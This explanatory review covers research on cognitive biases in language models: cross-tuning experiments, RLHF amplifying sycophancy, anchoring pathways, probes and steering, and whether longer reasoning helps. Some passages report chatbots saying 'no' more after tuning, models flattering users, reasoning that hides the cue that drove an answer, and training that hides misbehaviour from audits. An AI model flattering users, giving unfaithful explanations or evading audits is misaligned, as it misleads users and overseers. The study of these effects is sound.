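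The decoy results were less consistent. Mistral-Instruct scored 0.24 when the decoy was meant to favour the more expensive item, but Flan-T5 scored −0.18. Flan-T5 almost always chose the more expensive item even without a decoy. When the researchers added a worse and even more expensive decoy, the model sometimes chose it, which no familiar human bias would produce.

The base models may have scored near zero for bias because they barely processed the questions, which would weaken the comparison. In the decoy test, davinci chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was, so a decoy could have little effect on its choice. On the belief problems, the GPT-3 models became more biased as they became more accurate. Similarly, the smallest models in the reflection tests gave few tempting answers because they gave few sensible ones.

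A further test on Mistral supports this doubt. When the researchers put a few solved examples in the prompt to show the format, the base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without examples. The examples were arbitrary choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, so they are unlikely to have taught the bias. The base model probably had it already and needed only to be shown what kind of answer to give. The other base models stayed near zero even with examples. But Chinchilla, also a base model, had shown a strong belief bias in the experiments by Dasgupta and colleagues. So a higher score after tuning could mean that tuning created the bias or that it made an existing one visible.

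### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They chose two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, because the makers of both had published the instruction data and the tuned versions had different biases. OLMo's makers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. Google had tuned T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a single-question format. After this tuning, OLMo scored −0.13 on the certainty effect and T5 scored 0.17. On belief bias for valid arguments, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

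The researchers then tuned each base model separately on each dataset, a procedure they call cross-tuning. This gave four combinations: OLMo with Tulu-2, OLMo with Flan, T5 with Tulu-2 and T5 with Flan. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. They measured 32 biases in every model, 30 of them with the business scenarios by Malberg and colleagues. The other two were the certainty effect and belief bias.

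Each model therefore had a profile of 32 scores. If the instruction data determine a model's biases, the models tuned on Flan should have similar profiles regardless of their base model. If pretraining determines them, the models built on T5 should have similar profiles regardless of their instruction data.

The researchers measured the resemblance with the *silhouette score*. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its group, and b its average distance from those in the other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all the models. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and is near 0 when models are about as far from their own group as from the other.

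Grouping the models by base model gave a score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and an average of 0.014 for random groups. A clustering algorithm that was given no information about the models' origins also reached 0.104 when it divided them into two groups. On more detailed profiles, with a separate score for each business scenario, its groups matched the base models with two exceptions. The researchers had picked these models for their opposite biases, which mostly survived the swap. On the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones.

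Itzhak and colleagues concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments. Their comparison favours pretraining over the choice of instruction data, but the score of 0.104 is low. Models with the same base were on average only about 11% closer to each other than models with different bases, and the figure for models with the same instruction data was about 4%. Much of a model's bias profile must therefore depend on something else, including chance. Some biases came out near zero with one seed and much higher with another, so one model's bias score is weak evidence about its training data. Even when the researchers repeated a model's original recipe and averaged over three seeds, the new scores correlated with the original model's at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

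The tuning method may also have made pretraining look more influential. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Lighter tuning is less able to change what a model learned in pretraining. The researchers address this concern with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a second collection of conversations. These models also grouped by base model.

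All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and their tuning was light. If Kirchner is right that heavy training after pretraining creates new circuitry, the result may not hold for current chatbots. The experiment also did not test human feedback, because both datasets consist of requests and answers to imitate. T5 and OLMo differ in design as well as in pretraining text, so a bias caused by a network's design would count here as a pretraining bias.

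The two studies by Itzhak's group tested different things, although their results seem to disagree. The 2023 study tested whether tuned models are more biased than base models. The 2025 experiment compared only tuned models, so it shows which source better predicts the pattern of biases, not whether tuning increases them. Both results could hold if almost any instruction tuning brings out biases and pretraining largely determines which ones. For example, OLMo's belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.00 in the base model to 0.53 after its original tuning.

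### Why chatbots say no

Tuning seems to make chatbots strongly prefer inaction in moral dilemmas and answer differently depending on whether "yes" or "no" stands for an action. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested four chatbots (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and groups of 285, 474 and 491 people on such dilemmas. Some dilemmas came from past research and history, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. Others came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

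People and chatbots both show *omission bias*, a preference for inaction even when acting would do more good. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others at some cost to oneself, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The chatbots also chose it about half the time when it required action, such as quitting a job, but 99.25% of the time when it required only carrying on as before.

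The chatbots also tended to answer "no". Suppose someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question asks whether the person should leave the call to help, and the other asks whether the person should stay on the call instead of helping. Anyone who answers "no" to one version should answer "yes" to the other. 404 Media reports that the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the chatbots.

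Whether omission bias is an error depends on one's ethics, since many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Nobody has a comparable defence for giving different advice when the same question is reworded.

To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. PsyPost reports that the chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the base model and Centaur did not. The base model's result alone would be weak evidence because, as in the 2023 comparison, the model may not have processed the questions well enough for the wording to matter. Centaur is a better control because it had also been tuned. The cause was therefore probably something specific to tuning for use as a chatbot.

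The comparison covers only one model family, and it can't show which part of the chatbot tuning was responsible. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, blamed efforts to make the model behave in ways that the company and its users considered good. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might teach it to say "no" more generally, but testing that would require a version of Llama without refusal training.

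These findings mostly concern different biases and different training from those in the cross-tuning experiment. The 2023 comparison did not include the tendency to say "no" or omission bias as Cheung and colleagues tested it, and developers of commercial chatbots typically use people's ratings of responses as well as examples to imitate. The findings do conflict with the broad conclusion that tuning makes only minor adjustments, which can't be true of every bias. Imitation is a natural explanation for a bias that is common in human writing, but a poor one for a tendency to say "no" that people barely show.

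### How ratings can amplify a preference

Training amplifies raters' preferences, which may help explain *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of raters prefer a response that agrees with it to one that corrects it. By the same formulas as for wrong answers that raters find convincing, the agreeable response scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With a penalty of strength 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, so a model that began at even odds would end up agreeing 98% of the time.

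This calculation shows what ideal training would do. It assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, that all agreeable responses get one score and all corrections get another, and that training reaches the mathematical optimum. It also assumes that the two responses are equally well written and that the raters' preference depends only on agreement.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds. A model that agreed with the false belief 1% of the time before this training would end up doing so 37% of the time. One that agreed once in 10,000 times would still agree in fewer than 1% of cases. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general formula. If p is the original chance of agreeing, the change is

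p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeable responses, m₀ is the average over the corrections, and Z is the average over all responses, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2 and zero at p = 0 or 1, so when a model reliably gives the right answer, training has little sycophancy to amplify. Sycophancy should therefore be worst on questions where the model is uncertain, which are also the questions where confirming a user's mistake does the most harm.

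The mechanism reinforces whichever response raters prefer, true or false. If 60% of raters preferred the correction, the same training would push the odds 58 to 1 toward the truth.

Training can make a model agree more often even when corrections score higher on average. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeable responses score 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 2. The agreeable responses average only 0.2. With a penalty of strength 2, training lowers the odds of agreeing by about 9%. With a penalty of 0.5, it more than doubles them, because a weaker penalty allows stronger optimization, which gives more weight to the few highest-scoring responses. A developer who checks only average scores, or only a lightly trained model, could miss this increase.

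Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Which response is kept depends only on how the responses rank, not on how far apart their scores are. Suppose every agreeable response scores even slightly higher than every correction, and the model writes ten responses, each equally likely to be agreeable or a correction. A correction is then kept only when all ten are corrections, which happens about once in 1,000 times. A bare majority of raters preferring agreement would therefore have the same effect as a near-unanimous one.

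There is evidence that raters favour agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards were often higher for agreeing with a false belief, and that this difference in reward caused the models' behaviour to drift in every setup they tried. They also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI said its models' behaviour had worsened because it gave too much weight to short-term preference signals.

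Recently measured effects are smaller than the one calculated for even odds. In the 2026 probability tests by Avena and colleagues, a wrong answer presented as the user's opinion lowered accuracy by only 11%. Perhaps the models were already fairly confident, or their developers had trained them against sycophancy. The comparison is only a rough one, because a drop in accuracy doesn't show what the models would have done before training on ratings. Another model's explanation misled them more than the user's opinion did, so deference to the user was not the main problem.

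The same arithmetic applies to any preference that raters share. It could explain why the certainty effect rose from 0.24 in davinci-002 to 0.67 in davinci-003, if raters thought the sure $3,000 was the more sensible recommendation. It could also explain belief bias, if raters share that bias.

Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for responses that agree with the user by just enough to keep training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with 60% of raters, the reduction would be 0.405. This would require a reliable way to detect agreement, and it would not remove any sycophancy the model had before this stage. A similar correction for anchoring or framing would be harder to define, because no single response shows the bias.

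### Looking for a bias inside the network

Researchers can also look for a bias in a model's internal activity. Many behavioural tests cannot show whether a model was biased or was sensibly using a hint, and they provide little evidence of how tuning changed the bias. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied number anchoring in base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options. Before each question, they placed a sentence about a slot machine that showed a number. In one case, the true answer was 27 days and the slot machine showed 15 or 49. The control prompt had a string of Xs in place of the number.

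This resembles Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment. A reader has no reason to think a slot machine's output is related to the answer, so Thorstad's defence, that models reasonably treat information in the prompt as useful, is much weaker here than for programming exercises.

The base and tuned versions of Qwen and Llama all shifted their estimates toward the anchor. In base Qwen, the average estimate moved by 11% of the range of options after a low number and 13% after a high one. In tuned Qwen, it moved by 14% and 20%. Llama's shifts were smaller, and tuning increased the effect of low anchors but reduced that of high ones. The tuned models were less consistent. Both anchors moved estimates in the expected direction on 93% of questions for base Qwen but 66% for tuned Qwen, and on 85% for base Llama but 58% for tuned Llama. So anchoring was clearly present before tuning, and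 whether tuning made it stronger depends on the measure.

To trace the effect, the researchers treated each network as a set of connected components. For each question, they measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the correct option and the option that matched the anchor. They then ranked the connections by how much they estimated each one contributed to the change in this difference when the anchor was present. To check the ranking, they set the top connections to their values without the anchor and everything else to its values with the anchor, then measured how much of the effect disappeared.

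The best method of ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means that a small part of the network accounts for the whole effect. Rankings of entire components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. Anchoring therefore seems to depend on how components pass information to each other, rather than on a few biased components that a developer could switch off.

Low and high anchors acted through largely the same pathways. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections for each were the same. Base and tuned versions of a model shared almost as many, at 64–66%, but their top connections were not interchangeable. In base Qwen, the model's own top 5% accounted for 92% of the effect of a low anchor, while the tuned version's top 5% accounted for only 29%.

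This fits the idea that pretraining creates the bias and tuning changes how it operates. It also means a fix developed on a base model needs retesting after tuning. But the evidence comes from 100 multiple-choice questions, and Owusu and colleagues found that the tuned Qwen model's answers could move away from the anchor when there were only two or three options. A model might use other pathways when it writes a number freely instead of choosing one.

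### Detecting biases and steering against them

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried to detect biases from a model's internal activity and then reduce them. They studied two large models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and sorted biases into four families: errors of judgment, such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy; effects of how information is presented; social stereotypes; and response habits, such as choosing the first option in a list.

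For detection, they used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use a direction in the network's activity to separate two kinds of prompt. Their first probes were more than 99% accurate but useless, because they had learned to detect an instruction to think carefully that appeared at the start of only one kind of prompt. The researchers then gave both kinds of prompt guidance in the same form, stating either that a mental shortcut could usually be trusted or that it could lead to errors. The new probes averaged 97.8% accuracy.

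That number is less impressive than it looks because the new probes detect whether the prompt recommended the shortcut, and a model can be given such advice without following it. A monitor would need to detect that a model is about to give a biased answer when the prompt doesn't mention shortcuts. Probes trained on one model also did no better than guessing on the other.

To reduce the biases, the researchers used *activation steering*, which alters the network's activity while it runs. They replaced h, the activity at some layer, with h − αv, where v is the direction associated with a bias and α sets the strength. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26–32%. Llama's average score on 25 tests of general ability fell by less than one percentage point. Qwen's fell by 19.0 points with steering against judgment biases, by 10.8 with steering against presentation biases, and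 by about one point or less with steering against social and response biases, which needed only weak steering.

A control experiment makes these reductions hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues also steered in random directions, and the directions they had learned did better by only 1.6%. A direction learned for one family of biases was also about as effective against another family as against its own. The researchers take this to mean that many directions affect biased behaviour. A simpler explanation is that almost any strong enough disturbance disrupts a habitual answer, which would also explain why strong steering damaged Qwen's other abilities. Under either explanation, the method does not isolate a bias and remove it.

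Simply asking a model not to be biased sometimes works. Telling the models to ignore the order of the options made their choices much less dependent on position, an improvement of about 40 points on the researchers' scale. But the warnings about judgment biases slightly lowered accuracy, and in Kirchner's experiment a warning about the halo effect made no difference.

### Whether training can remove a bias in general

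Developers can often train a model to stop making a particular mistake, but it is harder to make the improvement carry over to situations that look different. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, says that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

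Research that Anthropic published in May 2026 gives an example of poor generalization. The company trained models on cases similar to a test for harmful behaviour by agents. The models then scored better on the test but did no better in audits that had played no part in the training. The researchers called such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

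The same thing could easily happen with cognitive biases, though neither source is about them. A developer could train a model on thousands of versions of the disease problem until it gave the same answer whether the wording mentioned lives saved or deaths. The model might still advise an investor differently depending on whether a risk was described as a 90% chance of keeping the money or a 10% chance of losing it. Tests based on the disease problem would miss this. The same may already have happened with the classic probability paradoxes that Avena and colleagues rewrote.

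Itzhak and colleagues noted in 2023 that the decoy and certainty tests, like the disease problem, have no correct answers to reward. A developer could instead reward a model for giving the same answer to both versions of a question, but the model can earn that reward by always choosing the certain option or always choosing the first one. Belief bias tests do have correct answers, but training a model to ignore whether a conclusion is plausible might improve its logic and harm its common sense.

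Anthropic had more success with training data that was less like the test. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why, improved Claude's behaviour in situations very unlike those documents. So did training on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas. Teaching the model to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective than demonstrations of good behaviour alone, which were often not enough.

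The timing of such training may matter too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values after pretraining but before the usual tuning. Two models given identical tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which documents had been used. As in the cross-tuning result, earlier training changed the effect of later training.

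By analogy, a developer might reduce framing effects by teaching a model, before tuning, why two descriptions of the same outcome should lead to the same choice. The experiments on values make this worth trying, but they don't show that it would work. Models trained on internet text still show framing effects, even though that text already includes many explanations of framing.

Itzhak and colleagues suggest intervening even earlier, by tracking bias scores during pretraining and removing the examples that contribute most. This could work for a bias with a few identifiable sources. But *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) argues that cognitive biases pervade language itself, so a developer who tries to remove them has to choose which to keep. Removing every text in which someone trusts a plausible conclusion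 or talks about losses differently from gains would leave very little to train on.

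## Whether longer reasoning removes the biases

According to dual-process theory, people avoid a bias when slow thinking catches the intuitive mistake. Hagendorff and colleagues suggested that written-out reasoning steps serve as slow thinking in a language model. If so, a reasoning model should be less biased than a similar model that answers immediately, and its biases should shrink as it writes more.

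The effect of longer reasoning may depend on what causes a bias. Writing out reasoning steps should weaken a bias that comes from too little computation, but a bias learned from human text or human ratings could survive, because the same model writes the steps and can repeat the error in them.

### Bias and the length of reasoning

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested the prediction directly on 30 of the business scenarios by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias. Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba answered a control version and a biased version of every scenario, ten times at each setting. The total was 12,350 calls, including some extra prompts for testing a remedy for anchoring. A positive bias score again means a shift toward the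 human bias.

Kraishan tested each of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on and off. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 always reason, so Kraishan compared them with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct, which also differ from them in training.

Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, but the number the models actually used was very different. Claude averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three higher limits, and GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 at all three. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged roughly 1,300 to 1,600 and often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the tokens used rather than the limits requested.

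The reasoning models were not less biased than their counterparts. Their scores averaged 0.031 higher in absolute value, about a third of a step on an 11-point scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .157). The 95% interval ran from −0.010 to +0.074, so reasoning probably did not reduce the scores by more than a tenth of a step. Within each model, bias did not reliably fall as the reasoning got longer.

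The range of reasoning lengths was narrow, however. Only Claude's reasoning varied much with the limit, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario, so the experiment did not test much longer reasoning. Raising the limit may not make models reason longer, since Claude stopped at around 600 tokens when it could have used 8,192, much as people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem tend to stop early.

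### Biases that run backwards

Only anchoring ran in the human direction. The other five biases had negative average scores.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
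| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

With five scenarios per bias and a correction for testing six biases at once, only anchoring (p = .037) and framing (p = .010) differed reliably from zero. In the disease problem, a model with a reversed framing effect would choose the gamble when the options mention lives saved and the certain option when they mention deaths. It would be as inconsistent as a person, but an auditor who checked only for the human pattern would miss the inconsistency.

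The framing result is hard to reconcile with the average of +0.41 that Malberg and colleagues found using the same collection of scenarios. Kraishan notes that the new test used newer models, fewer scenarios and averages of ten answers, and suggests that heavy tuning on human preferences may have pushed the models past neutral. Four of the biases were reversed in all seven models. Kraishan considers this too uniform to come from the choice of scenarios, but every model answered the same five scenarios for each bias, so a quirk in those scenarios, or in how the scoring assigned directions to the answers, could shift all seven models' results the same way.

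The loss aversion scores are also hard to interpret. Kraishan notes that someone who maximized the average payoff would show the reversed pattern on these choices too. If so, a sensible chooser would not score zero, and a model that reasoned its way to the higher average payoff would look more biased. Loss aversion accounts for roughly a third of the average bias in the comparison between reasoning models and their counterparts, so it could hide a real improvement on the other five biases.

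### Conflicting results on anchoring

In Kraishan's test, anchoring was as strong with the longest reasoning as with no reasoning. Other researchers have found less anchoring in reasoning models, but their comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models haggle over 161 items from an online marketplace. In some negotiations, the prompt told the seller to open above its target price. This raised the final price by about 29% of the gap between the two sides' targets when the buyer was Qwen2.5, and by 18% when the buyer was QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5. OpenAI's o1 resisted this tactic no better than GPT-4o until the prompt warned the buyer about it. With the warning, the increase was 14% of the gap for o1 and 22% for GPT-4o. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller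 opened at $2,850 and GPT-4o, despite the warning, agreed to pay $2,400, while o1 held out for $1,950.

The reasoning models also got better prices when the seller used no anchor, so they may simply be better negotiators. An opening price is some evidence of how hard the seller will bargain, so making concessions in response to it isn't clearly an error.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 questions. Forty included an irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine, and the other 60 first asked whether the answer was above or below some figure. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the effect was both statistically significant and fairly large. Qwen3 in its thinking mode was anchored on 22% of the questions, DeepSeek-R1 on 25%, and GPT-4o, which does not reason first, on 27%. The smallest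 model was anchored on 61%.

Those figures could reflect model size more than reasoning, because the reasoning models were also among the largest. On the questions with irrelevant numbers, GPT-4o had a slightly lower anchoring rate than DeepSeek-R1 (13% versus 15%).

Asking an ordinary model to reason seems to help even less. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions from a prediction game, such as the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa. Each prompt included a relevant fact and then an "expert" forecast that was either high or low. On one question, the high and low forecasts were 16 units apart. GPT-4o's average answers were 15.3 apart at baseline, 15.9 apart when it reasoned step by step, and 15.6 apart when it was told to ignore the forecast. It may be sensible for a model to follow an expert's forecast, but it is a failure to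 do so after being told to ignore it.

The type of question may explain some of the disagreement. Owusu and colleagues summarize an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman, in which confident models could resist anchors even when their own answers were wrong, while unsure models shifted toward the anchors even when their answers were right. Reasoning can make a model more confident of a fact it partly recalls, but there are fewer facts to recall when the question is what share of a budget to spend on advertising, as in Kraishan's scenarios.

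### Tasks on which thinking hurts

Psychologists have found several tasks that people do worse when they think in words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six of these tasks in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* and found that written reasoning also hurt the models' performance on three.

One task was to learn an artificial grammar. A hidden set of rules generates strings of letters, and the model sees 15 examples and judges whether a new string follows the same rules. People can do this by feel without being able to state the rules, and do worse when told to put their reasons into words. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered at once and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Guessing would get 50%. On a smaller set of problems, the early reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7% right, compared with 94% for GPT-4o answering at once. Most of the other models also did worse when they reasoned first,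 though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not.

In another task, models learned labels for ten vehicles by guessing and being corrected. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the number plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 passes through the list to learn the labels when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight out of ten because it kept applying the rule based on that one feature, even though its prompt already contained all the right answers. People who try to explain the labels make the same mistake. Explicitly telling the model to match number plates brought its performance back up.

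The last task on which reasoning hurt performance was recognizing faces, which are hard to describe in words. All six models that could read images scored lower when they reasoned first, although one of the drops was small enough to be due to chance.

Reasoning did not consistently hurt performance on the other three tasks, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between people and models. People choosing between apartments do worse when they deliberate over more features than they can remember, but a model can reread the whole list, so reasoning mostly helped. People also get worse at spotting a contradiction after trying to explain how both statements could be true, but on one set of such problems GPT-4o improved from 53% to 94% with reasoning, perhaps because it had learned formal logic from its training text. Reasoning made no clear difference in judging how far a glass can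 tilt before it spills, a task that relies on a feel for movement that the models probably lack.

These tests measured accuracy rather than cognitive bias, and the models are now old. But longer reasoning can still lead newer models from a right answer to a wrong one. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking improved answers about what people mean in social situations but worsened some answers about everyday physics, where the first answer had sometimes been correct.

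### Reasons for an answer already reached

Longer reasoning can't correct an answer if the model has in effect settled on it before writing anything. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a cue in the prompt can change a model's answer without the written explanation mentioning it. Chen and colleagues found the same with reasoning models in 2025. When a cue influenced those models, they mentioned it less than half the time, according to Kraishan's summary.

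In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied this with three small models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "An expert indicates the answer is A". If it switched to the hinted option, the researchers classed its reasoning as motivated. They excluded cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint and trained a classifier on the model's internal activity. The classifier could predict a switch before the model had written a word, about as well as another language model could detect one by reading the full reasoning.

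The hints changed the models' answers more often on common-sense questions than on algebra. The most effective hint was a made-up earlier reply in which the model had already chosen an option, followed by a request to explain its reasoning, which is practically a request to justify that option. Some of the other switches may also have been reasonable, since an expert's opinion is evidence, but the models should have mentioned the expert in their explanations.

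Early commitment also occurs without hints. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models with up to nine billion parameters on questions with two possible answers. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from a model's activity just before it began to reason. On questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, the probe correctly distinguished a case that ended in "yes" from one that ended in "no" about 99% of the time or more. On logical deduction the figure was 69–88%, where 50% is chance. Reasoning also generally improved accuracy the most on logical deduction, so the models seem to have worked out many of those answers as they wrote.

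Cox and colleagues then altered the models' activity to push them toward the wrong answer. Sometimes a model invented a fact to support that answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Other times it stated true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. This shows that a model can construct an argument to fit an answer, but the researchers kept altering its activity throughout the reasoning, which does not happen with an ordinary prompt. They also tested a reasoning model, which rarely changed its answer.

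An early answer may be right, and the explanation that follows may be sound. The early answer is a problem when it is biased and the reasoning only justifies it. This could explain why longer reasoning did not help in Kraishan's test, but Kraishan did not examine the models' internal activity.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes a related shortcut in questions about what other people believe. Models often started from the answer options and looked for a way to justify one. Making them work out an answer before matching it to an option reduced the problem. Models also failed more often when they reasoned for longer. Harder questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the failures, but limiting the length of the reasoning improved the results, so some of the extra reasoning was probably harmful.

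Human rationalization looks much the same, in that a person reaches a conclusion for one reason and offers another. Motivated reasoning, as psychologists use the term, also requires that the reasoner want the conclusion. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) use Kunda's (1990) definition, in which the reasoner plays up the reasons for a desired outcome and plays down the reasons against it. When they rewarded a model for one kind of behaviour and then instructed it to do the opposite, it produced more of this one-sided reasoning as training went on. The reward in that experiment takes the place of a desire. The experiments with hints may have no equivalent, because the hint may simply make one answer more likely, so "rationalization" describes their results better than "motivated reasoning" does.

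Rationalization is easier to prove in a model than in a person, because a researcher can ask the model the same question with and without the hint, and it will have no memory of the other attempt.

### Changing the prompt or the answer format

Telling models to think harder has done little to reduce anchoring. When Huang and colleagues told two small models to consider each question carefully, the share of questions on which the models showed anchoring rose slightly, from 35% to 37% for Llama and from 40% to 43% for Qwen. Giving Llama helpful background information raised its share to 51%. Having the models set out a standard for judging the question before answering lowered Llama's share to 25% but left Qwen's about the same.

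In Kraishan's test, an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested for it. The average reduction was 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and anchoring clearly increased in one of the seven models. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .057). With only five scenarios, even a reduction in every one is weak evidence, because five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16. It isn't clear why restating an anchor would weaken it, especially since Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on the questions where it resisted it.

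Showing a model opposing anchors works better in some cases. When Lou and Sun gave GPT-4 both the high and the low forecast, its answers returned almost exactly to their original values on the eight questions where those values lay between the forecasts. On the other four, its answers stayed far from the original values. The method therefore works only if the anchors lie on both sides of a sensible answer, and a user may have no way of knowing whether they do.

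People's estimates can improve when they guess more than once and average the guesses. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tried this with language models, asking for either a single estimate or five weighted estimates and taking the weighted average of the five. The study covered GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the open models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. Jhang published the plan for the main tests in October 2026, before collecting the data for them.

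The 45 planned tests covered both the biases themselves and the effect of the format. Eleven gave a reliable result in the predicted direction, or in either direction where the plan didn't predict one. Only one of these effects was clearly larger than the minimum that Jhang had judged worth caring about, and it was harmful. In that test, gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then had to give the event's probability, which should be 100%. Asking for five estimates increased its error by about 10 percentage points. The same change reduced Sonnet's error by about 4 points.

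The effect on anchoring also depended on the model. The anchoring index is 0 when an irrelevant number, the anchor, has no effect on a model's estimates, and 1 when the estimates move as far as the anchor does. Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 when it gave five estimates instead of one, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet showed little anchoring even with one estimate. But GPT-6.1 Sol could answer many of the questions from memory, so its result may not apply to questions it can't answer that way.

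The models showed almost no base-rate neglect to correct. Suppose 1% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people. By Bayes' rule, someone who tests positive has a 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, chance of having the condition. People who ignore the base rate give a much higher figure. Jhang used base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, and the models' single answers followed the formula so closely that the planned tests for base-rate neglect were pointless. Asking for five estimates reduced accuracy by about one point for Sonnet and 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B.

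Those questions set out the numbers clearly, but a small follow-up used four problems written as stories. On these, the older GPT-4o mini was off by an average of 10.9 points when it gave one estimate and 19.3 when it gave five. The error fell to 6.4 points when the prompt pointed it to the right calculation by leading it through the steps of updating a probability. A larger follow-up traced the harm to the request for weights, which raised errors by 2 to 4 points. Using the weights to calculate the average made almost no difference.

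To test conjunctions, Jhang wrote new character sketches in the style of the Linda problem. One described a keen birdwatcher named Tomasz, and Jhang asked for the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%, and its five estimates averaged 1.9%. On average, Sonnet and the higher setting of Gemini rated combined statements like this one as less probable than the unlikely part alone, as they should. These averages can hide errors on particular sketches.

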